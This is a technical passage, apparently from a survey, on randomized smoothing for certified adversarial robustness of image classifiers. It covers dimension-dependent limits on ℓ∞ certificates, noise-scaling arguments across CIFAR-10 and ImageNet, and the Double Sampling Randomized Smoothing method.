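Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the guarantee also weakens with dimension for any other independent noise with finite variance. The proof relies on the fact that averaging over pixels cancels independent noise but not a change in the same direction everywhere. At σ = 1, noise typically moves the mean brightness of an ImageNet image by 1/388, or 0.0026, while an attacker who adds 2/255 to every coordinate moves it by 0.0078. A base classifier that labels images by mean brightness would therefore be easy to fool.

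Suppose the coordinates of η are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which is symmetric about zero and has variance σ². Let S be their sum. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance dσ². Let f answer A if the sum of an image's coordinates exceeds that of x by at most t, and B otherwise, where t is chosen so that S exceeds t with probability 1 − p_A. Then A receives exactly a share p_A of the vote at x.

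Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, given only its variance. For a symmetric quantity such as S, half of these large deviations are positive, so

1 − p_A = P(S > t) ≤ dσ²/2t², which gives t ≤ σ√(d/(2(1 − p_A))).

The attacker adds ε to every coordinate, which raises the sum by dε. Label A now wins only the noisy copies with S ≤ t − dε. Once dε exceeds t, this threshold is negative, and by symmetry A has no more than half the vote. The ℓ∞ radius that any valid certificate can give is therefore at most t/d, and so at most

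σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).

For a general ℓp norm, the same change has size εd^(1/p). Multiplying by d^(1/p) gives the bound

σ / (√(2(1 − p_A)) · d^(1/2 − 1/p)),

which shrinks with dimension whenever p is above 2.

At p_A = 0.99, a better noise distribution than the Gaussian could at most about triple the certified ℓ∞ radius, since the bound is 7.1σ/√d and the Gaussian certificate is 2.33σ/√d. The gap widens as p_A approaches 1. For the highest p_A that 100,000 samples can establish, the bound is 85σ/√d and the Gaussian certificate is 3.81σ/√d.

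Most of that gap comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which allows much larger deviations than a sum of many independent terms usually has. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is approximately Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term. The threshold t is then close to σ√d·Φ⁻¹(p_A), and t/d is close to σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, which is the Gaussian certificate. For a fixed noise distribution and a fixed p_A, replacing the Gaussian therefore gains almost nothing when the image is large enough. The approximation is least reliable when p_A is extremely close to 1.

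Kumar and colleagues sharpened their bound for generalised Gaussian noise, a family that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise. For large d, they replaced the factor 1/√(1 − p_A) with one of order √ln(1/(1 − p_A)). Since Φ⁻¹(p_A) grows at the same rate as p_A approaches 1, Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best in this family.

They also bounded the ℓp radius for two kinds of uniform noise. For noise uniform in a cube of half-width b, the bound is of order b/d^(1 − 1/p), which for ℓ∞ is the 1/d decline calculated above. For noise uniform in an ℓ1 ball of radius b, the bound is of order b/d for every p. But the standard deviation of each coordinate in that ball is also about 1.4b/d, so at a fixed noise level per pixel this second bound does not depend on dimension.

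### What every noise distribution must satisfy

The argument from sums requires independent coordinates. Blum and colleagues dropped this requirement and allowed any distribution D on the d coordinates, including noise that moves neighbouring pixels together. They considered a guarantee that, for every base classifier, no change of ℓp size up to ε can alter the smoothed label when the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than a share γ of the vote.

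Such a guarantee requires the noise distribution to stay almost the same after any permitted shift v. Specifically, the total variation between the original and shifted noise, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region, cannot exceed γ.

Suppose it did. Then some region would hold a share s of the original cloud and only q of the shifted one, with s − q above γ. Let f answer A with probability 1 − q/2 inside the region and ½ − q/2 outside it, and B otherwise. A short calculation shows that A's share of the vote on any cloud is

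½ + (the cloud's share in the region − q)/2.

On the original cloud, A's probability is more than ½ + γ/2, so A leads B by more than γ, which was supposed to make the label safe. On the shifted cloud, A's probability is exactly ½, so A loses its majority and the guarantee fails.

It remains to show how wide the noise must be. In one dimension, cut the line into intervals as long as the shift. Far from the centre the intervals hold almost no noise. Moving inwards from there, the probabilities can rise from interval to interval by no more than the total variation in all, so no interval holds more than γ. The noise must therefore spread over at least 1/γ intervals. A separate argument from Chebyshev's inequality covers larger values of γ. Together they show that noise along the direction of a shift of length L has a mean square of at least

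(L²/200) · (1 − γ)/γ².

One wide direction would not be a problem, since the noise could be large there and small everywhere else. But the attacker has many long shifts to choose from, all perpendicular to each other. In four dimensions with an ℓ∞ limit of ε, four of them are

(ε, ε, ε, ε), (ε, ε, −ε, −ε), (ε, −ε, ε, −ε) and (ε, −ε, −ε, ε).

Each of the four shifts has ℓ2 length 2ε, and the noise must be wide in all four directions. Doubling the dimension doubles the number of shifts, because each vector v gives two new ones, (v, v) and (v, −v), and the new vectors are again all perpendicular. If d is a power of two, repeating this step gives d perpendicular shifts of length ε√d. Otherwise the attacker uses only as many coordinates as the largest power of two below d, which for ImageNet is 131,072 of the 150,528.

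By Pythagoras's theorem, the mean squares along perpendicular directions add up to at most the mean squared length of the whole noise vector. For general p, each shift has length of order εd^(1/2 − 1/p). Adding more than d/2 directions and allowing for the rounding down to a power of two gives

E‖η‖₂² ≥ (ε²d^(2 − 2/p)/800) · (1 − γ)/γ².

Dividing by d shows that the average mean square per coordinate must grow as d^(1 − 2/p). Blum and colleagues then removed the noisiest coordinate, applied the theorem to the rest, and repeated. This showed that at least 99% of the coordinates need variance of this order, not just a few very noisy ones. For ℓ∞, the variance grows in proportion to d and the standard deviation in proportion to √d.

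Gaussian noise has the same growth rate. Blum and colleagues showed that σ = 4.5(ε/γ)d^(1/2 − 1/p) is enough to keep the total variation below γ for every permitted shift. They concluded that certifying in ℓ2 and dividing the radius by √d is almost optimal. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used differential privacy to reach a similar conclusion. Its analysis gives a minimum noise magnitude of order d^(1/2 − 1/p), and Gaussian noise comes within a factor of order √(log d) of that minimum.

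The inequality's constants are much weaker than its growth rate, and Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise them. For 8/255 on ImageNet with γ = ½, the inequality requires an average standard deviation of only 0.61 per coordinate, whereas a two-label Gaussian certificate needs 18. The factor 1 − γ also makes the inequality nearly uninformative for certificates that need almost unanimous votes, which are the ones that matter on ImageNet. The theorem therefore shows how the required noise grows with dimension, but is of little use for estimating how much noise a particular ImageNet certificate needs.

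### Noise that leaves images distinguishable

A lower bound on noise doesn't directly limit what smoothing can do, because a classifier might stay accurate despite the extra noise. Yang and colleagues raised this objection to Blum and colleagues' result. Noise with infinite variance would also satisfy every lower bound on variance. Yang and colleagues therefore set out to show that smoothing cannot be both robust and useful, without measuring the noise.

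They called smoothing useful if it has two properties. First, whenever a label has at least ½ + s of the vote at x, it must keep at least half the vote at every input within distance ε. Second, for any two inputs at least distance 1 apart, some base classifier's vote must differ between them by at least a fixed amount. Without the second property, a designer could add so much noise that every image looked the same, and the smoothed classifier would be perfectly robust but give every image the same label.

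Their theorem is that the robust radius ε of any useful smoothing is at most of order

min(1, 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p)).

For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d. It holds for every noise distribution, and also when the distribution changes from image to image.

The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions. Nearby images must map to distributions with small total variation between them, while distant images must map to distributions that are far apart. How much such a map must distort distances depends on the norm's cotype, a geometric property that describes how large a sum of vectors is when their signs are random. If d vectors each change a different coordinate by 1, their sum has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 whatever their signs. Under total variation, the sum of d unit-size vectors with random signs has an average size of at least a constant times √d. Any map between the two geometries must therefore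 stretch some distances about √d times more than others, which limits the radius to order 1/√d.

The theorem applies only when s is below a fixed but unspecified fraction of the required difference in votes. It therefore concerns certificates available to labels with a modest majority and does not directly cover a method that certifies only near-unanimous votes.

The requirement to keep inputs distinguishable is also stronger than image classification needs, although Yang and colleagues considered it very mild because any base classifier may tell the two inputs apart. If a single coordinate changes from 0 to 1, the original and changed images are at ℓ∞ distance 1, but an image classifier has no need to distinguish them. With Gaussian noise at σ = 3.2, the level that 8/255 requires with 100,000 samples, the total variation between the two images' noise distributions is only 0.12, so the noise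 nearly erases the difference. By contrast, two ImageNet images that differ by 0.1 in every coordinate are 38.8 apart in ℓ2 distance, or 12 standard deviations, and an ideal classifier could still tell them apart almost perfectly. The theorem thus leaves open whether large photographs differ in enough pixels for a trained network to recognise them under noise that grows with √d.

### Why the change comes at p = 2

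All of these bounds contain the factor d^(1/2 − 1/p). For p ≥ 2, this factor is the greatest ℓ2 length of a change whose ℓp norm is 1. If p is 2 or less, an attacker can do no better than putting the whole change into one coordinate, which gives a length of 1 in any dimension. If p is above 2, the attacker gets a longer change by spreading it evenly over all coordinates. On an ImageNet image, the factor is 1 at p = 2, 7.3 at p = 3, 20 at p = 4 and 388 for ℓ∞.

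Yang and colleagues' theorem implies that the radius still cannot grow with dimension for ℓ1 and ℓ2. They saw this pattern in their ℓ1 experiments, where they could certify a useful share of images at radii of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The ℓ2 radius falls with dimension only if the designer holds the total length of the noise fixed, which means adding less noise to each pixel of a larger image. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a loss with dimension even for ℓ2, and quotes an upper bound on the radius for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds roughly a share p_A of the noise. The typical length of Gaussian noise is σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the bound is about 5σ on images of any size.

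*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) derives ℓp certificates for generalised Gaussian noise from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The paper shows that the radius of these certificates shrinks to zero as p grows. This result applies only to Hayes's own certificate, so it does not rule out better ones. At any fixed dimension d, a Gaussian certificate gives a radius of at least R/√d for every p.

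The radius from the Kullback–Leibler argument vanishes because the noise is matched to the ℓp norm. As p increases, the noise approaches a uniform distribution. Shifting a uniform distribution even slightly makes its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original infinite, because each distribution then contains points that the other cannot produce. The overlap argument still gives uniform noise a small positive radius.

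Hayes also considered approximating ℓ∞ with a large finite p. For an ImageNet image, p must reach about 1.35 million before the ℓp ball fills 99% of the volume of the corresponding ℓ∞ cube.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

The results of Kumar, Blum and Yang and their colleagues all concern certificates that meet two conditions:

- The certificate uses only the probabilities with which f returns each label on noisy copies of x.
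- It must be valid for every base classifier that has those probabilities.

CERTIFY meets both. Kumar and colleagues limited their bounds to certificates based on the probabilities of the two leading labels. Yang and colleagues proved their theorem for two labels and left open whether smoothing designed for many labels could do better, but they noted that existing certificates handle the top label and the runner-up separately, so the theorem's limit applies to them too.

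The proofs show that a larger certificate would be wrong for some base classifier. Kumar and colleagues use a classifier that sorts images by total brightness, and Blum and colleagues use one that gives random answers with carefully chosen probabilities. A network trained on photographs may not behave like either of these, and its smoothed version may withstand ℓ∞ changes far larger than R/√d. But we cannot establish this from the class probabilities at x, because the brightness classifier could produce the same ones.

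*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* calls these results the "ℓ∞ barrier". Getting past it requires measuring something else about f or restricting which base classifiers the certificate must cover. Yang and colleagues pointed to an existing algorithm that collects many more statistics about the base classifier and obtains larger radii, but it ran 100 times slower than methods that use only the probability of the leading label.

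## Do higher-resolution images tolerate enough extra noise to compensate?

To keep an ℓ∞ guarantee constant as images grow, σ has to grow in proportion to √d. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples d, so σ has to double. Cohen and colleagues argued that a larger version of the same picture can tolerate this extra noise. They show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, with noise of σ = 0.5 added to both. The bird is easy to make out in the larger image but not in the smaller one.

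### Averaging blocks of pixels

Viewing the large image from a distance in effect averages neighbouring pixels. Averaging each block of k by k pixels shrinks the image and divides the noise's standard deviation by k, because each block contains k² independent noise values. Averaging over 4 by 4 blocks therefore turns a 224-pixel image with noise of σ = 2 into a 56-pixel version with noise of σ = 0.5.

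Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem for blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, and the same proof works for any k. Start with a base classifier f′ for small images, smoothed with noise level σ′. Define a base classifier for large images that first averages the blocks and then applies f′:

f(x) = f′(pool(x)), smoothed with σ = kσ′.

Averaging each block of a noisy image gives the average of the image plus the average of the noise in that block. The blocks do not overlap, so the averaged noise values are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ′, the same noise f′ received before. Every label keeps its probability, so the two smoothed classifiers give the same answer. But the radius is now kσ′Φ⁻¹(p_A), k times what it was.

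Suppose f′ labels 97.7% of the noisy 56-pixel copies "hummingbird" at σ′ = 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, the certified radius is 1.0 for the small image and 4.0 for the large one. Since √d also rises fourfold, from 97 to 388, the ℓ∞ radius is 2.6 brightness levels for both images.

The number of samples doesn't change either, because it depends only on R/σ. Enlarging ImageNet images to 448 pixels raised the minimum number of samples for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 from 5,900 to 12 billion, but only because σ stayed at 1. Doubling σ to 2 brings the minimum back to 5,900.

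The fourfold ℓ2 radius does not make the hummingbird any harder to attack. An attacker who has a perturbation for the small image can repeat each of its pixels in a 4-by-4 block to get a perturbation of the large image that looks the same and has four times the ℓ2 length. No shorter perturbation of the large image can have as large an effect after averaging, since averaging shrinks any perturbation's length by a factor of at least four. A radius of 4.0 at 224 pixels thus covers the same visible changes as a radius of 1.0 at 56 pixels, so by this argument higher resolution neither improves nor reduces robustness.

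A network trained on large noisy images may do better than one that averages blocks, because it can also use detail that averaging destroys. The theorem gives only a lower bound on accuracy, set by how accurately f′ classifies small images. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet requires σ = 3.2 with 100,000 samples. Reducing such an image to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels would leave noise of 0.46, and f′ would have to label nearly every noisy thumbnail correctly. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, which chooses among only ten labels, certified 8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.5. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at that image size would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

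### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

ImageNet images are seven times as wide as CIFAR-10's. If the two tasks were equally hard, the averaging argument would allow seven times the noise and seven times the ℓ2 radius. Results at a single noise level could not show such an increase, because with 100,000 samples no image of any size can receive a radius above 0.95 at σ = 0.25, and about half of the CIFAR-10 images in Cohen and colleagues' results already have a radius of 0.4 or more. Comparing datasets at equal σ tests only whether larger images get a more unanimous vote. Testing whether they also tolerate a larger σ requires results at several noise levels, which Cohen and colleagues provide. The table gives certified accuracy at four ℓ2 radii. Accuracy at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy.

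| σ | Images | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | CIFAR-10 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | ImageNet | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.5 | ImageNet | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| 1 | ImageNet | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% |

The vote is more unanimous on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, about half of the correctly labelled ImageNet images reach a radius of 1.5, compared with an eighth of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. But the smoothed classifier labels a smaller share of ImageNet images correctly. If an incorrect label counts as a radius of zero, the average radius at σ = 0.5 is roughly 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet, which is far less than a sevenfold increase.

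ImageNet classifiers don't tolerate much more noise than CIFAR-10 classifiers. Between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1, accuracy falls only slightly more slowly on ImageNet, from 67% to 44%, than on CIFAR-10, from 77% to 47%. Shrinking an ImageNet image to 32 pixels a side would reduce noise of σ = 1 to σ = 0.14. At a similar noise level, σ = 0.12, Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 83% of images.

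The likely explanation is that ImageNet is a harder task. CIFAR-10's ten classes are broad, such as ships and horses, while ImageNet's 1,000 include many breeds of dog. Suppose two breeds differ in a marking that is 0.1 brighter on one than on the other. If the marking covers 28 by 28 pixels, averaging over it reduces the noise from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.018, well below the difference in brightness. If it covers 4 by 4 pixels, averaging reduces the noise only to σ = 0.125, which is more than the difference. Higher resolution therefore lets a classifier tolerate more noise only if it doesn't need the extra detail, and telling ImageNet's classes apart often requires that detail.

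The same ℓ∞ guarantee requires a larger ℓ2 radius on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and fewer images reach it. At σ = 0.25, at least 42% of CIFAR-10 images have an ℓ2 radius large enough to cover a change of 2/255 to every coordinate. On ImageNet, covering that change requires a radius of 3.04, and Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of images at 3.0, using σ = 1. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* attributes low ℓ∞ radii on large datasets to ℓ2 radii that do not increase with the number of dimensions.

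CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in number of classes as well as number of pixels, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of dimension. A cleaner test would use the same ImageNet photographs and labels at several resolutions and choose the best σ for each.

### An upper bound with √d in the denominator

Other papers go further and describe the ℓ2 radius as falling with dimension. The claim goes back to *Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021), which derives two upper bounds on the ℓ2 radius that smoothing can certify. Both apply to any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin (η and −η are equally likely), even if its coordinates depend on each other.

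The first bound is

R < (5/√d) · ρ,

where ρ is the radius of a ball, centred on x, that contains a share p_A/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷) of the noisy copies. That share is p_A plus a sliver. Wu and colleagues proved the bound by looking for one base classifier with the right p_A and one perturbation that defeats it. Their classifier answers A inside a ball with one side cut off by a flat boundary, and the perturbation points straight across that boundary.

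This works because, in many dimensions, almost all of a ball lies close to any flat surface through its centre. A typical point's length is spread over all d coordinates, so it moves only about ρ/√d in any one direction. If the boundary is 5ρ/√d from x and the noise is spread equally in all directions, only about 3 in 10 million of the noisy copies in the ball fall beyond the boundary. If the noise is uneven, this share varies with direction but has the same average, so the attacker can pick a direction where it is no larger. Either way, the rest of the ball still holds a share p_A, and A wins the vote at x with the required probability.

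Shifting the cloud of noisy copies across the boundary by slightly more than 5ρ/√d puts its centre outside the region where f returns A. Because the noise is symmetric, at most half of the shifted cloud can remain in that region, so A loses its majority. Any certified radius based on p_A alone must therefore be smaller than this distance.

The bound measures noise by the size of a ball instead of by variance, so it also applies to noise with infinite variance, which the variance requirements of Blum and colleagues do not constrain. It gives no limit when p_A is within 5 × 10⁻⁷ of 1, because it would then need a ball that holds more than all of the noise. But establishing such a p_A would take about 14 million unanimous votes at α = 0.001.

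The second bound replaces ρ with a radius that depends on both the image and the noise distribution. It comes from a classifier that outputs A in two such regions instead of one, and it has the same factor of 5/√d. For noise spread equally in all directions, Wu and colleagues extended both bounds to ℓp norms with p above 2, where the factor becomes 5/d^(1 − 1/p).

### What the 1/√d decline holds fixed

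For Gaussian noise, ρ is close to σ√d, so its product with the factor 5/√d hardly changes with d. The factor is therefore consistent with the Gaussian formula, which contains no d. At p_A = 0.999, the bound is 5.8σ for an 8×8-pixel image, 5.2σ for a CIFAR-10 image and 5.03σ for an ImageNet image. The Gaussian certificate is 3.09σ for all three.

The bound on the ℓ2 radius falls only if σ shrinks as the image grows. Wu and colleagues plotted their first bound for σ = 1/√d and p_A = 0.999, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses the same setting to plot a falling ℓ2 bound. In this setting, the whole noise vector has a length of about 1 at any image size, and the radius falls as 1/√d only because σ does.

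Suppose a CIFAR-10-sized image gets p_A = 0.999 at σ = 0.25. The table shows what happens when the image grows to 224 pixels per side, depending on what the designer keeps the same. It assumes p_A stays at 0.999 and ignores sampling error.

| Image and what stays the same | σ | Total noise length | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (starting point) | 0.25 | 14 | 0.77 | 3.6 |
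| 224 pixels, same total noise length | 0.036 | 14 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 224 pixels, same noise per coordinate | 0.25 | 97 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 224 pixels, same noise after averaging to 32 pixels | 1.75 | 679 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d, stays constant in d, or grows as √d, depending on the row. Every row uses the same certificate, so these differences are not evidence of a weakness that the Gaussian formula obscures.

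Keeping the total noise length the same is an odd choice for images, because the length of the image itself, as a list of pixel values, also grows as √d. A uniform mid-grey image has a length of 28 at CIFAR-10's size and 194 at ImageNet's, so noise of constant length weakens relative to the image as resolution rises. At σ = 1/√d, the noise on an ImageNet image has a standard deviation of two-thirds of one brightness level, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A network would label nearly every noisy copy alike, but the sampling limit would still limit the radius to 0.0098, enough to cover a change of only 2.5 levels in a single coordinate. A designer who wanted a larger radius would add more noise.

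The accuracy lost to noise limits how large a σ a designer can choose. In Cohen and colleagues' results, noise with the same σ lowers accuracy by about the same amount on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This puts ImageNet close to the row with the same noise per coordinate, although neither extreme describes the real data exactly.

The theorem implies that designers cannot improve on this row by redistributing a fixed total length of noise, for example by correlating the noise in neighbouring pixels, because the attacker will use whichever directions get less noise. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a compatible result for a family of distributions called exponential standard Gaussians. It derives an exact formula for the family's certified radius, which converges to the ordinary Gaussian formula as d grows.

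That convergence is plausible for noise spread equally in all directions. At σ = 0.5, the length of a Gaussian noise vector on an ImageNet image is 194, give or take about 0.35, so almost all noisy copies lie on a thin shell around the image. Another such distribution with a shell of the same size gives nearly the same noise along any single direction, and so nearly the same certificate.

### How close the bounds come on real images

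Wu and colleagues tested their second bound on 100 random CIFAR-10 images, using a network trained with noise. They report that the gap between the certified radius and their bounds is small on real data. For Gaussian noise, the certificate was already known to be the largest possible given p_A, so a small gap mainly supports using Gaussian noise over other symmetric distributions.

The gap between the first bound and the Gaussian certificate depends heavily on p_A, because in high dimensions ρ barely changes with p_A while the certificate does. On a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, the bound is 1.7 times the certificate. At p_A = 0.9, the bound is still 5.1σ, but the certificate is only 1.28σ, a quarter of the bound. For an image with a modest majority, the first bound therefore doesn't rule out noise that certifies a much larger radius than Gaussian noise does, though such noise may not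 exist.

### Why training with noise helps

Wu and colleagues also argue that training with noise can alleviate some of these limitations in practice. The factor 5/√d stays fixed, but training can help the network tolerate more noise. If the network still recognises images at a higher σ, ρ can be larger, and both the bound and the certificate rise.

A network trained only on clean images is unlikely to label copies this noisy correctly, because its training included nothing like them. The copies lie on a shell far from the original photograph, so hardly any resemble it, and Cohen and colleagues point out that the distributions of noisy and natural images then barely overlap.

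Their case for training on noisy copies starts from the probability that f labels a noisy copy correctly. Ideally, training would maximise the logarithm of this probability, summed over the training images. But f is either right or wrong on each copy, and a count of right answers provides no useful gradient for training. They replace the count with the network's softmax score for the correct class, which varies smoothly between 0 and 1. The goal is then the logarithm of the average score. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least the average of the logarithms, which is what ordinary training maximises when the training images are noisy. Training on noisy copies therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation of the ideal goal.

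The noise in training should match the noise in certification. Cohen and colleagues fixed σ at 0.5 for certification and found lower certified accuracy whenever they had trained the network at a different noise level. Too little noise in training seemed to reduce accuracy more than too much.

Training with noise may not always help. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) derives an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs when there are two labels. The bound suggests that training with noise can increase this error for some data. A higher upper bound does not prove that the error is higher, but it is a reason to compare training with and without noise on a new dataset before spending compute on certification.

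## Can a second noise distribution give larger certificates?

The impossibility proofs for ℓ∞ certificates assume that the designer knows only how f votes under one noise distribution. A second vote under a different distribution gives the designer more information about f, but it requires either more samples in total or fewer per vote. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* builds a certificate from both votes.

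### Ruling out the half-space

An ordinary Gaussian certificate is small because a half-space classifier could have produced the same p_A. A vote under a second noise distribution can show that f is not that half-space.

Suppose an ImageNet image has p_A = 0.84, which gives an ordinary radius of 0.99σ, and we split its noisy copies into two groups at the median length of their noise vectors. A half-space classifier depends only on the noise along δ, which is nearly independent of the total length, so it would return A on about 84% of each group. Now suppose f returns A on 99.9% of the copies with shorter noise and 68.1% of those with longer noise. The overall share is still 84%, but the half-space no longer fits the two groups' results.

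The worst classifier that does fit has a separate flat boundary for each half, 3.09σ from x for the shorter noise and 0.47σ for the longer noise. After a shift of length r, label A keeps a share of

½Φ(3.09 − r/σ) + ½Φ(0.47 − r/σ).

This equals ½ when r/σ is midway between 0.47 and 3.09. The certified radius therefore rises from 0.99σ to 1.78σ, although f and the smoothed classifier have not changed.

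In the ideal case, the second distribution covers exactly the region where f returns A. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* proves that with two labels, the certified radius then equals the true robust radius. Every noisy copy drawn from the second distribution receives label A, so f returns A throughout the region. The region's probability under the first distribution is exactly p_A, so f returns A nowhere outside it. But choosing such a distribution requires already knowing f's decision region.

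### Noise of widely varying length

Ordinary Gaussian noise is a poor choice for this method because, on a large image, nearly all its vectors have almost the same length, and a real network is unlikely to do better on the slightly shorter ones. Using a second Gaussian with a smaller σ doesn't help either. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 22.2 at σ = 0.4, so the two sets of noisy copies lie on separate shells, and f's votes on one shell give almost no information about its votes on the other.

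Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the experiments with the original code and also tried the method with ordinary Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius fell slightly, from 0.503 with one vote to 0.496 when half of the samples went to a second vote.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* therefore smooths with a generalised Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

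‖η‖₂^(−2k) · exp(−‖η‖₂²/2σ′²), with σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k)).

Setting k = 0 gives the ordinary Gaussian. The choice of σ′ keeps the mean squared length at σ²d for every k, but as k approaches d/2 the lengths spread out. The ImageNet experiments use k = d/2 − 4. At σ = 0.5, the middle 80% of noise vectors have lengths between about 128 and 251, and f can do much better when the added noise vector is shorter.

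Call this smoothing distribution P and the second distribution Q. Only P defines the smoothed classifier. On ImageNet, Q is P restricted to noise vectors no longer than some length T. The designer sets T after the first vote so that the ball of radius T contains at least half of P's probability, and more if p_A is high. On CIFAR-10, Q has the same k as P but a σ one-fifth smaller, which worked better there. Let q_A be the probability that f predicts A when the noise is drawn from Q.

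### From two votes to a radius

Let F(η) be 1 if f answers A at x + η and 0 otherwise, with values in between for a random f. For a given δ, the certificate comes from this optimisation problem:

minimise E_P[F(η + δ)] over all functions F with values between 0 and 1,

subject to E_P[F(η)] = p_A and E_Q[F(η)] = q_A.

If the minimum exceeds ½, δ cannot change the smoothed label of any classifier that fits both votes. Without the second constraint, the Neyman–Pearson lemma solves this minimization problem.

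F has a value at every point in d-dimensional space, so nobody can search over it directly. The dual problem replaces it with two numbers, λ₁ and λ₂, one for each constraint. Write p and q for the densities of P and Q. The worst classifier answers A exactly where

p(η − δ) < λ₁p(η) + λ₂q(η).

The left side is the density of the shifted cloud, and an attacker who designs f wants to assign as little of it as possible to A. The right side is a point's contribution to the two required shares, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂. When λ₁ and λ₂ are chosen so that the region's shares match p_A and q_A, its share of the shifted cloud is the minimum. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* proves that the two problems have the same answer, so changing the form of the problem does not weaken the certificate.

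When Q is a truncated version of P, λ₁ and λ₂ are easy to find. Let c be the share of P inside the ball of radius T. Then q equals p/c inside the ball and zero outside, so the density ratio p(η − δ)/p(η) must be below λ₁ + λ₂/c inside and below λ₁ outside. The algorithm finds the inner threshold from q_A by binary search, then the outer threshold from the part of p_A outside the ball, p_A − c·q_A. Both distributions are the same in every direction, so each probability reduces to a one-dimensional integral over the noise length. The algorithm repeats these steps within a binary search for the largest radius at which the minimum stays above ½. On ImageNet this takes about 3 seconds per image, on top of roughly 200 seconds for running the network on the noisy copies.

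### Dividing the failure probability

Sampling gives only intervals for p_A and q_A, and either interval may be wrong. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* allows each a failure probability of α/2, so by the union bound both are correct with probability at least 1 − α. With the usual α = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, each interval gets a failure probability of 0.0005 and 50,000 samples. For a unanimous Gaussian vote, this split would lower the sampling limit from 3.81σ to 3.61σ, almost entirely because there are fewer samples.

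The certificate must hold for every pair of values in the two intervals. For p_A, the risk comes from lower values, but for q_A both ends of the interval matter. For a given p_A, the certificate is smallest when q_A equals the share that the ordinary worst-case classifier would give class A under Q, and it grows as q_A moves away from that share in either direction. If the interval for q_A includes that share, the second vote doesn't rule out the ordinary worst case, and the radius is no larger than the ordinary one. The minimum is a convex function of p_A and q_A, so the algorithm can find the worst pair without trying them all.

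On ImageNet, the method skips Q when the first vote is unanimous and draws the remaining copies from P, because narrowing the interval for p_A is then more useful. (The paper's argument covers the certificates issued after this switch. Adding the failure probabilities of the two branches allows a total of up to 2α, which halving α throughout would fix.)

### When the ℓ2 radius grows with √d

With ordinary Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, the ℓ2 radius grows with dimension only if p_A does. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* finds that, at σ = 0.5, p_A has similar distributions on test images from ImageNet and TinyImageNet, which consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs.

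Its main theorem gives a condition under which two votes do better. The condition, (σ, P_con)-concentration, concerns Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ. Choose T so that ‖η‖₂ ≤ T with probability P_con. Then f satisfies the condition at x if

P[f(x + η) = y given ‖η‖₂ ≤ T] = 1,

where y is the correct label. In other words, f makes no mistakes on noise shorter than T, except on a set of probability zero.

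Suppose this holds, P is a generalised Gaussian with d/2 − 15 ≤ k < d/2, and Q is P truncated at T. The theorem states that for large enough d the method certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least

0.02σ√d.

Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ when d is at least 25,000, as the proof requires. This condition covers ImageNet but not CIFAR-10. At σ = 1, the ℓ∞ radius is about five brightness levels, twice what an ordinary Gaussian certificate can reach on ImageNet with 100,000 samples. The ℓ2 radius cannot grow faster than √d because pixel values have a fixed range.

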